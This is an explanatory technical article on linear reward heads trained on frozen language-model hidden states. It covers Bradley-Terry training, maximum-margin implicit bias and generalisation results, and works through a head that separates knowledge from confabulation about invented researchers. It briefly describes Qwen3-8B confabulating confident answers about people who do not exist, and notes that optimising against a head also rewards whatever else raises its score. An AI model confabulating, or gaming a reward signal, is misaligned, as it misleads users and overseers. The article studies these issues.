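# Linear reward heads on frozen language models: what they read and what their accuracy shows

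## Hidden states, probes and reward heads

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which carry information about the text, such as its topic, its tone and sometimes whether a statement in it is true. A linear reward head is a very small function that turns some of those numbers into one score for a response. People build such heads to compare responses by a property that is hard to write down as a rule, such as admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. They can then pick the highest-scoring responses or train a model to produce more like them. A head needs little compute and is often almost perfectly accurate on data like its training data, but it is much less clear what that accuracy is evidence for.

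### From text to vectors

Suppose someone asks a model "Who was Aldous Quillfeather?", a made-up name, and the model replies "I don't know that name." The software splits the prompt and response into, say, sixteen tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward block then adds an adjustment based on that vector alone. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer.

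A language model produces one hidden state per token per layer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze built a head of this kind on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For 16 tokens, this model produces 576 hidden states, or about 2.4 million numbers. A head that reads a single hidden state uses only 4,096 of them, so whoever builds it has to choose a layer and a token.

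Preference learning uses the last layer by default. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a linear head on the last token's final hidden state. Other layers often do better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained linear heads on Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. The best layer was four below the top in the smallest model and twelve below in the two largest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the last layer. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer slightly below the middle before running any experiments, and when they later tested ten depths, they found almost no improvement from using a different one. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 mostly small models on 13 datasets and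 found that the best layer depends on the task, the type of model and how tokens are combined. Few of those models generate text, so the specific depths may not carry over to a model like Qwen3-8B, but testing more than one layer is probably still necessary.

The choice of token raises a similar problem. Text-generating models are causal, meaning that each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt and response, which is why *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats it as a kind of summary. The alternative is pooling, which merges the vectors of many tokens into one. Mean pooling averages the values in each dimension, and max pooling keeps the largest. Averaging nearly erases a signal present at two tokens out of two hundred, while max pooling preserves it, along with any abnormally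 large value.

There is no known general rule for choosing between reading the last token and pooling over the response. Li and colleagues lost 7.5 points when they read the last token instead of averaging. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found no advantage in averaging. *Measuring Concept Content* tested three tasks about environmental, social and governance content, and got its best results from the last token on one and from max pooling on the other two. A quick pilot can also pick the wrong option. Li and colleagues' quick comparison on stored hidden states ranked the last token first at three of four model sizes, but the full training run reversed that result.

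### One score from one vector

Once the vector h is fixed, a linear head computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Take a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2, 1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = 0.1. Then

s = 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1

The real thing differs only in length. On Qwen3-8B, w has 4,096 entries.

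The head measures how far h extends in the direction of w and ignores everything at right angles to it. The hidden state (4, 2, 0.5) also scores 1.1. Two of its three numbers have doubled, but their effects on the score cancel. Two responses can therefore differ in many ways inside the model and still get the same score.

Because the head is linear, applying it to mean-pooled states gives the same score as applying it to each token's state and averaging the results. The score from a head on the last token's state can't be broken down by token in this way, and any information the head uses about earlier words must have reached that state through attention.

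### Pairs, margins and test data

A score of 1.1 can't be interpreted on its own. Heads of this kind learn from contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt that differ in the behaviour of interest, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For a question about the invented Aldous Quillfeather, "I don't know that name" would be chosen and "He was a Scottish botanist" rejected. kalomaze made similar pairs from questions about invented researchers. These are synthetic contrasts, because a procedure assigned the labels rather than a reader judging each response.

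If the botanist response has the hidden state (2, 1.5, 0.25), its score is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1. The margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score, here 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Both scores contain the constant b, so it cancels, and Li and colleagues omit it from their reward heads. Training adjusts w to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, which shrinks as the margins grow.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, with each tie counted as half. If the chosen response scores higher in 90 of 100 pairs, ties in 4 and scores lower in 6, the accuracy is 92%. The size of the margin between the two scores doesn't affect accuracy, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

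Studies of probes more often report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can differ from pairwise accuracy. If the chosen and rejected responses score 1.1 and 0.1 on one prompt, and 5 and 4 on another, pairwise accuracy is 100%. But AUROC compares every chosen response with every rejected one, including those from other prompts. The chosen response scores higher in only three of these four comparisons, since 1.1 is less than 4, so the AUROC is 0.75. Training on pairs compares responses only within a prompt, so it doesn't directly train the head to give comparable scores across prompts. A head with perfect pairwise accuracy may still be useless with a fixed cut-off, such as "flag everything below 2".

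Neither number is very informative when measured on the pairs that the head trained on, because 4,096 adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Researchers therefore test the head on held-out data, for example by training on 900 pairs and testing on the other 100. The held-out pairs usually come from the same process as the training pairs, with the same kind of prompt and the same model writing the responses. A distribution shift occurs when the new data come from somewhere else, such as when a head trained on questions about invented researchers is tested on questions about invented medicines.

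### Two histories of one formula

The formula w·h + b reached language models by two routes, one of which began as a way of inspecting networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks without letting the classifiers influence the networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers. A probe tests whether information about some factor is present in a given part of a network. In ResNet-50, a network that labels photographs, probe error on unseen images fell from 0.94 near the bottom to 0.31 at the top.

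That fall occurs because later layers make the answer easier for a linear function to extract. They add no information about the photograph, since each layer works only from the output of the layers below. Alain and Bengio also point out that ordinary training pushes a classifier's last layer to make these same classes linearly separable. Language model training does not push the last layer to separate responses that admit ignorance from those that don't, which may be part of the reason the best layer for a reward head is so often an earlier one.

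Probes on language models have much the same form. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) takes the hidden state at the last token of a sentence, computes w·h + b, and converts the result into a probability.

The other route began with the need to train language models towards qualities that only people could judge, such as cheerful or vivid prose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a copy of GPT-2 with a randomly initialised linear function on its final output vector learned to predict their picks. This copy became a reward model, which scores responses to a prompt so that better ones should score higher. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-2 to raise that score. They found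 that 5,000 comparisons were enough to train for style.

In that design, the linear layer outputs the score, but training also changes the network beneath it. This is still the usual practice. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural propriety, applies w·h + b to the last token's hidden state and fine-tunes the whole network beneath the linear layer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a 72-billion-parameter model with a linear predictor on top and trains it on human preference pairs.

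A linear reward head on a frozen model is a probe, since both compute a linear function of the model's hidden state. The reward head learns from pairs, while most probes learn from single labelled examples, and people use its score differently.

### What freezing changes

A frozen model's weights stay fixed while a component on top of it learns. In the smallest model that Li and colleagues used, training changes 2,048 parameters and leaves about two billion fixed. Training the whole reward model can create new features when the existing ones are inadequate, but a linear head on a frozen model can only use information that a weighted sum can extract from the chosen layer at the chosen tokens.

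Freezing the language model is a handicap for predicting broad human preferences. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, expected untouched hidden states to be a poor basis for rewards, and tuned the language model along with the head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared frozen and fully trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model. With 40,000 training pairs, the frozen model reached 63.9% on held-out pairs and the fully trained one 68.8%. With 400,000 pairs, the fully trained model rose to 72.1% but the frozen one did not improve (63.8%), which suggests that the hidden states limited its accuracy. In *OR Else* (2026), a head on a frozen 1-billion-parameter model reached only 60–61% on the pairs it was trained on. The heads in these last two papers were small nonlinear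 networks, which are more flexible than a weighted sum, so the restriction to linear functions cannot explain the poor results.

Heads on frozen models can score higher when the training pairs differ in a narrower way. Li and colleagues trained heads on 15,000 curated preference pairs and, separately, on 15,000 pairs in which a program had damaged a correct image caption. On the five benchmark categories used to compare heads, training on the curated pairs gave 54.4% with the model frozen and 61.3% with it unfrozen. Training on the damaged captions gave 58.4% with the model frozen. How much freezing lowers the score evidently depends on which distinction the pairs train the head to make.

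A low score from a frozen model is ambiguous, since the property may be absent, present in another layer, or present in a form that no linear function can extract. A high score shows that the distinction was available before the head was added, but not that the network had learned it. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

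### Five claims

If a head reaches 99% held-out pairwise accuracy on synthetic contrasts, people may use that number to support any of five claims. They are listed here from weakest to strongest, according to how much further evidence each one needs. The claims do not form a strict hierarchy. For example, a head could stay accurate on other data while reading something that the model never uses.

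1. The head separates new pairs of the same kind. Held-out accuracy measures this directly.
2. The head reads the intended property. It responds to the admission of ignorance, say, and not to the fact that such admissions tend to be short.
3. The head holds on other data, such as new topics or responses from another model.
4. The head reflects something the model uses, so that the distinction plays a part in what the model writes and is not merely readable from outside.
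5. People can optimise against the head. They can select or train responses for high scores and get more of the property itself, even though the search will also favour anything else that raises the score.

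## How a linear head learns from pairs

Training a linear head means searching for a weight vector w that scores the chosen response above the rejected one in as many pairs as possible. A small change in w usually leaves every ranking the same, so pairwise accuracy doesn't show how to adjust w. The search can use the Bradley-Terry loss instead, because it changes smoothly with the difference between the two scores in each pair.

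### The loss and its gradient

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952, as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each competitor i has a positive strength pᵢ and beats competitor j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert gives the usual rewriting, in which each strength is e^r and the score r can be any number. The probability becomes

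P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

For a linear head, the competitors are two responses to one prompt, with hidden states h⁺ (chosen) and h⁻ (rejected). Write d for the difference vector h⁺ − h⁻. The margin is then w·d, and the loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct order:

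L = −ln σ(w·d)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair ranked in the wrong order by 3 has a loss of 3.05. A larger margin always lowers the loss, but no finite margin brings it to zero.

In 1973, Springall modeled a competitor's ability as a linear combination of measured features, according to the history in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). A linear reward head is the same model with a language model's hidden states as the features.

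To lower the loss, gradient descent needs to know how L changes with w. The derivative of −ln σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), and the derivative of the margin with respect to w is d. Multiplying them gives the gradient, −σ(−w·d) d. A step of size η against the gradient is

w ← w + η σ(−w·d) d

Each pair adds a multiple of its own difference vector to the weights. The multiplier σ(−w·d) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, so it is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair and close to 0 for a pair ranked correctly by a large margin.

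In the toy example about Aldous Quillfeather, the hidden state is (2, 1, 0.5) for the response that admits ignorance and (2, 1.5, 0.25) for the one that invents a botanist, so their difference is d = (0, −0.5, 0.25). With w = (0.5, −1, 2), the margin is 1.0 and the multiplier is σ(−1) = 0.27. One step with η = 1 changes w to about (0.5, −1.13, 2.07) and raises the margin to 1.08. The first weight doesn't change because both hidden states have the same first number, and in general a feature that never differs within a pair gets no training signal.

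The length of a step also depends on how far apart the two hidden states are. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of the gradient at the linear head is σ(−w·d) times the length of d. If two pairs are equally misranked but one has hidden states ten times as far apart, that pair moves the weights ten times as much and changes its own margin a hundred times as much, because the margin multiplies the step by d again. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, pairs about reasoning had the closest hidden states, often because a correct solution and a flawed one differ by a single error. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, improved accuracy on those pairs by more than 5% in some of their models. They trained whole networks, where the distance only bounds the gradient for the layers below the head, but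 the formula is exact for a head on a frozen model.

### The same thing as logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a linear classifier. It predicts that an example x has label 1 with probability σ(w·x + b) and minimises the negative log probability of the true label. This loss is the Bradley-Terry loss when x is the difference vector d, every label is 1 and b is 0. Reversing a pair, so that it becomes −d with label 0, gives the same loss because 1 − σ(−w·d) = σ(w·d).

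The head has no intercept b. When every difference is chosen minus rejected, every label is 1, so a model with an intercept could lower its loss just by raising b, without using the hidden states. Without an intercept, swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the margin.

Most probes are also logistic regressions, but they are trained on single labelled examples instead of differences, which may matter little. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) compared the two kinds of training on a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model, using conversations in which a person had picked one of two replies. A probe trained on differences ranked 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs correctly. A probe trained to label single replies as chosen or rejected ranked 60.8% correctly, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirin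 had taken a much larger gap as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but later withdrew that argument. The earlier numbers had not held up, and a linear probe couldn't have settled the question anyway, because w·(h⁺ − h⁻) always equals w·h⁺ − w·h⁻, the difference between two separate scores.

Logistic regression on fixed features is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(m)σ(−m), which is always positive, so the loss curves upwards along any direction in which some pair differs. Li and colleagues prove this and add that the loss is flat in every other direction. With 900 training pairs and 4,096 weights, at least 3,196 independent directions are flat. Gradient descent never moves w along them, so if training starts from random weights,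 part of that randomness remains in the finished head and affects its scores on new responses. Adding a penalty (λ/2)|w|² on large weights removes the flat directions and leaves one best w, which gradient descent with small enough steps reaches from any starting point.

This guarantee no longer holds once the network beneath the head is also being trained. Even for a frozen model, it covers only how well w fits the training pairs, so it doesn't help if the preferences in those pairs favor the wrong thing.

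### Two features and three pairs

Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, factual accuracy and length, and that training uses three pairs with these differences:

- (1, 3): the chosen response is more accurate and much longer
- (1, 2): it is more accurate and longer
- (0, 3): it is equally accurate and much longer

At w = (0, 0), every margin is 0 and every multiplier is 0.5, so the first step adds half the sum of the three pairs' feature differences to w. That half-sum is (1, 4). Averaging over the pairs would make the step shorter but wouldn't change its direction. After this step, the head gives length four times the weight of accuracy. The margins are 13, 9 and 12, so its training accuracy is already 100%.

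Suppose the chosen response in a new pair is more accurate but shorter, with the difference (1, −2). The margin is 1 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −7, so the head gives a higher score to the longer, less accurate response.

More training doesn't fix this. The loss is still above zero because margins of 13, 9 and 12 are finite, and training keeps reducing it by growing w and gradually turning it toward the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for a weight vector of fixed length. Here it is (1, 2). When both are scaled to length 1, (1, 2) gives margins of 3.13, 2.24 and 2.68, while (1, 4) gives 3.15, 2.18 and 2.91, so the smallest margin rises from 2.18 to 2.24. The weights (1, 2) still rank the new pair incorrectly, with a margin of 1 − 4 = −3.

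A better head also fits the training pairs. The weights (3, 1) rank all four pairs correctly, with margins of 6, 5 and 3 on the training pairs and 1 on the new one. But when both sets of weights are scaled to length 1, the smallest training margin for (3, 1) is only 0.95, less than half that for (1, 2).

The head would still misrank the new pair without the third pair, in which the chosen response's only advantage is length. Removing the third pair leaves the maximum-margin direction at (1, 2), because (1, 2) is the only difference that limits the smallest margin. The units of length matter more. If the third pair is removed and length is measured in units ten times as large, the remaining differences are (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.2), and the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0.2). This head correctly ranks the new pair, which is now (1, −0.2). In a real hidden state, the units are not chosen but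 depend on how far each property moves the vector. A property that moves it a long way has an advantage whether or not it is the one that the label names.

### Where training ends up

For real heads, as for this small one, many weight vectors usually rank every training pair correctly. If the differences from 900 pairs are linearly independent, as 900 vectors of 4,096 numbers normally are, some w gives every pair a margin of exactly 1, even with random labels. How the head ranks new pairs depends on which of these weight vectors training selects.

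Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under plain gradient descent, the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. This direction comes from the multipliers σ(−m), not from an explicit term in the loss. When margins are large, σ(−m) is close to e^−m, so the pairs with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient. With w = (1, 2) in the two-feature example, the multipliers are 0.0067 for the pair (1, 2), 0.0025 for (0, 3) and 0.0009 for (1, 3). If w doubles in length, the first multiplier becomes more than seven times the second. Eventually w grows almost entirely by adding multiples of (1, 2), and its starting point stops affecting its direction, although any random component in a flat direction keeps its absolute size.

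Convergence is extremely slow. As the number of steps t increases, the length of w grows like log t and the error in its direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. A head trained for a few hundred steps probably stops with w pointing between the first-step direction and the maximum-margin one.

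Most people use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. These optimizers rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam also tends to a maximum-margin solution, but with the size of the largest weight held fixed instead of the vector's length. In the two-feature example, this gives the direction (1, 1), with training margins of 4, 3 and 3. This head also gets the new pair wrong, with a margin of −1.

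Adam can approach either of the two solutions, depending on how it is implemented and run. Software adds a small constant to Adam's rescaling to avoid dividing by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that keeping this constant fixed leads to the ordinary maximum-margin direction, while removing it leads to the other solution. The number of examples per step can also matter: *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, trained on one example at a time, approaches the ordinary solution even without the constant. The maximum-margin direction is therefore a good guide to what a head tends to learn, but not an exact prediction for a head trained with Adam.

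### What an update does to other responses

A head is only useful if training on some responses changes the scores of others in a sensible way. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out this change for a head on fixed hidden states. One step on a training pair adds η σ(−w·d) d to w, so the score of any new response with hidden state h changes by

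η σ(−w·d) × h·(h⁺ − h⁻)

The new response's score rises if its hidden state has a larger dot product with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's, and falls if the reverse holds. In the toy botanist pair, d is (0, −0.5, 0.25) and the multiplier is 0.27. A new response with the state (1, 0, 2) has a dot product of 0.5 with d, so its score rises by about 0.13. One with the state (1, 2, 0) has a dot product of −1, so its score falls by 0.27. The new response's words affect its score only through the hidden state, so a head can rank a paraphrase correctly even if none of its words appeared in the head's training pairs.

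The same formula explains why no amount of training helps in the two-feature example. A step on one pair changes the margin of another by a positive multiple of the dot product of their differences. The new pair (1, −2) has dot products of −5, −3 and −6 with the three training pairs, so every training step lowers the new pair's margin. Starting from zero, gradient descent can reach only sums of positive multiples of the training differences. It can't reach the successful weights (3, 1), because all such sums rank the new pair wrongly.

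Razin and colleagues combined this analysis with the theorem by Soudry and colleagues. If some linear head can rank all the training pairs correctly and the hidden states stay fixed, then after enough gradient descent the trained head correctly ranks every new pair that the maximum-margin head does. Accuracy on new pairs therefore depends on how the hidden states are arranged. If they are arranged badly, the maximum-margin head may be no better than guessing.

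Their main interest was a comparison with implicit reward models, which have no head. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more probable it has become under the trained language model than under the original one:

r = β ln [π(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt)]

where π is the trained model, π₀ the original and β a fixed positive number. The final layer of a language model has a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose again that the hidden states are fixed, and also that each response is a single token. Training then never changes the rows of tokens that don't appear in the training responses. The scores of two unseen tokens under the same prompt therefore stay tied forever, which counts as 50% accuracy. The single-token restriction is a severe one, but only the result about implicit models needs it. The argument for the linear head works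 for responses of any length.

### The agree/disagree experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the difference on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They trained on 80 prompts and held out another 40. The chosen responses agreed in one of four hand-written forms, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected responses disagreed in one of four others, such as "My judgement: never". For the test, they replaced both with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

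Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly, including on held-out prompts. On the paraphrases, the models with a linear head still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. These are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained three times. Razin and colleagues trace the low score to the terms in the implicit model's update that depend on particular tokens. When two responses have similar hidden states but different tokens, those terms can be negative, so raising the score of "yes" can lower the score of "certainly".

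Training in this experiment adjusted every parameter and used Adam, while the theory assumes fixed hidden states and plain gradient descent. The 100% is therefore not a result about heads on frozen models. In a separate check much closer to the theory, the researchers took the language models before any reward training, computed the maximum-margin direction from the training responses' hidden states, and applied it to the paraphrased pairs. This direction ranked all of them correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% in the base models, so the hidden states already had the necessary arrangement without reward training.

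The test was easy, though. It had only two paraphrases of agreement and two of disagreement, and a reader could tell which were which without seeing the prompt. The agreements also sound more confident than the disagreements ("absolutely" against "I lean toward not really"), so a head that detected confidence could also have done well. The experiment is good evidence that a linear head can apply a distinction to new wording, but it is less certain which distinction the head applied.

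The advantage was smaller with more varied data, and sometimes it reversed. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again without freezing them, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons, and separately on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit |
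|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear heads generalized better to new wording, but not to new subjects. Heads trained on mathematics reached 97.1% on held-out mathematics but were near chance on chat and code. This fits the theory. A paraphrase tends to have a hidden state similar to the original's, so an update moves both scores in the same direction. But the formula does not imply that the difference between a right and a wrong proof has the same direction as the difference between a good and a bad chat reply.

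Razin and colleagues also found that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against the rival explanation that implicit models are weak because they have to learn both. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. After training on 1,000 small networks, an implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, and a linear-head model 98.0%, but the implicit model failed on every network when asked to produce a correct route.

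### What an unrestricted scorer would learn

Suppose a scorer could assign any number to any response, with no hidden state or weight vector to limit it. Li and colleagues derive what the Bradley-Terry loss would then teach it. Let chosen responses to a prompt come from one distribution, p, and rejected ones independently from another, q. Take any two responses, a and b. A pair with a chosen and b rejected turns up with probability p(a)q(b), and the opposite pair with probability p(b)q(a). If δ is the score of a minus the score of b, these pairs contribute

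−p(a)q(b) ln σ(δ) − p(b)q(a) ln σ(−δ)

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(δ) = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)]

The predicted probability that a wins should equal the share of these pairs in which it does win. Solving for δ gives

δ = ln [p(a)/q(a)] − ln [p(b)/q(b)]

One scoring rule achieves this for every two responses at once:

s(y) = ln [p(y)/q(y)] + a constant

The ideal score is the logarithm of how much more often a response appears among the chosen ones than among the rejected ones.

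Suppose the question about Quillfeather has only two possible responses. The chosen distribution gives "I don't know that name" 80% of the time and the botanist 20%, and the rejected distribution reverses these shares. The admission is chosen and the botanist rejected in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the remaining 32%, the two responses are identical. The ideal margin is therefore ln(64/4) = ln 16, or about 2.77. The formula gives the same margin, with scores of ln 4 for the admission and −ln 4 for the botanist.

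If chosen responses are more often honest and also more often short, the ideal score rewards both, because the formula has no term for quality. Giving chosen and rejected responses the same overall mix of lengths isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose half the responses on each side are short, but chosen responses are mostly short on topic A and mostly long on topic B, while rejected responses are the reverse. In an example by Li and colleagues with this structure, the ratio is 4 for some combinations and 1/4 for others, so the ideal score still depends on length. It stops depending on length only if the two sides have the same mix of lengths within each kind of content.

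When responses are compared only within a prompt, as is usual, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss, so scores for different prompts may not share a scale. Li and colleagues put all the scores on a single scale by comparing every chosen response in a small batch with every rejected one, including those for other prompts.

### Why real heads only approximate the ratio

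The derivation assumes that each rejected response is independent of its paired chosen response. Synthetic contrasts often break this assumption, because a program or a model makes the rejected response by editing the chosen one. If the edit in the two-response example always swaps one response for the other, the admission is chosen in 80% of pairs and rejected in 20%. The best margin then falls from ln 16 to ln 4, although p and q haven't changed. Li and colleagues use batches of eight, in which one comparison in eight is between a response and its own edit, so the best margin for the mixture is ln 11.

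The derivation also assumes that any response that appears as chosen could appear as rejected, and vice versa. If a procedure inserts an error into every rejected response, some responses can never appear as chosen. Their ratio of chosen to rejected probability is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. This is the perfectly separable case again, where the final w depends on the length of training, the optimiser and any penalty on w.

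Even with ideal data, a linear head can produce only scores of the form w·h. These match the log ratio exactly in special cases, for instance when the chosen and rejected hidden states follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions that differ only in their means. In other cases they can miss it completely. Suppose the only feature is length, coded as 0 (short), 1 (medium) or 2 (long). Medium responses make up 80% of the chosen ones and 10% of the rejected ones, and the rest are split evenly between short and long. An unrestricted scorer can give medium responses the highest score and get 85% of pairs right, counting ties as half. A linear head's score can only rise with length or fall with it. Both are equally bad, so the loss is lowest at w = 0, where every pair is a tie and accuracy is 50%. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and one combination of them may well indicate medium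 length, which would let a linear head score medium responses highest.

What a linear head with a penalty learns instead is

λw = average of σ(−w·d) d over the training pairs

Li and colleagues derive this condition by setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero. It makes w a weighted average of the difference vectors, with the most weight on the pairs where the head's loss is still highest. AdamW doesn't satisfy the condition exactly, because its rescaling changes the balance between the loss and the penalty. In Li and colleagues' one-weight example, quadrupling the rescaling factor raises the final weight from 0.40 to 1.04.

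In the two-feature example, a very strong penalty keeps w short and all the multipliers near 0.5, so w points along (1, 4). As the penalty shrinks towards zero, w turns towards (1, 2). At every strength in between, w is a sum of positive multiples of the training differences, so no choice of penalty makes the head rank (1, −2) correctly. Adding that pair to the training data changes the maximum-margin direction to (5, 1), and the head then ranks all four pairs correctly.

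## A worked case: telling knowledge from confabulation

The two-feature head in the last section learned to score longer responses higher because no training pair contradicted that pattern. In an experiment on frozen Qwen3-8B, kalomaze deliberately built contradictions into the training data. kalomaze wanted a head that gives a high score to a confident answer about a person the model has learned about, and to an admission of ignorance about a person who doesn't exist. By default, Qwen3-8B usually confabulates about an invented researcher, making up an answer and presenting it as fact.

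### The prefilled note and the flipped labels

Some of the prompts are detailed questions about researchers who don't exist. Others ask about influential real researchers, whom kalomaze chose by daily Wikipedia page views. Each pair needs a confident answer and a disclaimer, and the disclaimers are hard to obtain. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked the larger Qwen3-14B questions in Polish and counted no refusals in 1,600 answers, although 400 were about invented people and places.

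kalomaze got the disclaimers by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. The prefilled note states that the name is unfamiliar and that the reply will admit this and suggest that the person may not be real. It also asks for a short, conversational style, like that of a commenter on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With this note in place, the model will deny knowing even a famous researcher. kalomaze generated 64 completions with the note and 64 without it, though the post doesn't make clear whether those numbers are per question. The note itself is gone from the text that the head reads.

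If the disclaimer were always the chosen answer, the head would learn to reward denials of knowledge in general, including a denial of knowing who Marie Curie was. To prevent this, kalomaze marks the confident answer as chosen when the researcher is real and the disclaimer as chosen when the researcher is invented.

### A matrix that acts as one direction

kalomaze reports that an ordinary head, with 4,096 weights, did not converge reliably. The version that worked multiplies the hidden state x by a trainable matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, adds up the 4,096 results and multiplies the total by 0.01:

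s = 0.01 × Σᵢ (Wx)ᵢ

Adding up the entries of a vector is the same as taking its dot product with a vector of ones, written **1**. The score is therefore

s = 0.01 · **1**ᵀWx = v·x, where v = 0.01 · Wᵀ**1**

Each entry of v is 0.01 times the sum of one column of W. The matrix has about 16.8 million trainable numbers, but the head still measures how far the hidden state extends along a single direction. kalomaze points out that the two heads can represent the same functions and attributes the difference to optimisation.

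*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that also has a redundant stage. It compresses the hidden state to k components before fitting a logistic regression, but the finished detector is still one dot product with the original hidden state. The compression limits which directions the fit can reach, whereas the matrix W does not, so W can only change where v starts and how fast it moves during training.

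The change in speed is easy to work out. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to v. Each entry of W in column j contributes to v_j with a factor of 0.01, so its gradient is 0.01 g_j, and this is the same in all 4,096 rows. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes each of those entries by −0.01 η g_j. The resulting change in v_j is

0.01 × 4,096 × (−0.01 η g_j) ≈ −0.41 η g_j

A direct head would change by −η g_j, so under plain gradient descent the wide head behaves like a direct head with 0.41 times the learning rate.

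Adam reverses the comparison. According to *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced this optimiser, multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the steps unchanged, and no weight moves much further than η in one step. The factor of 0.01 in the gradient therefore has no effect on the step. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) attributes the direction of each weight's step to the sign of its gradient, and early in training, when successive gradients mostly agree, the size of the step is close to η. All 4,096 entries in a column have the same gradient, so they move together, and v_j moves by about

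0.01 × 4,096 × η ≈ 41η

In a direct head it would move by η. If we ignore Adam's small constant and any weight decay, a wide head with learning rate η follows the same path for the whole run as a direct head with learning rate 41η that starts from the same v.

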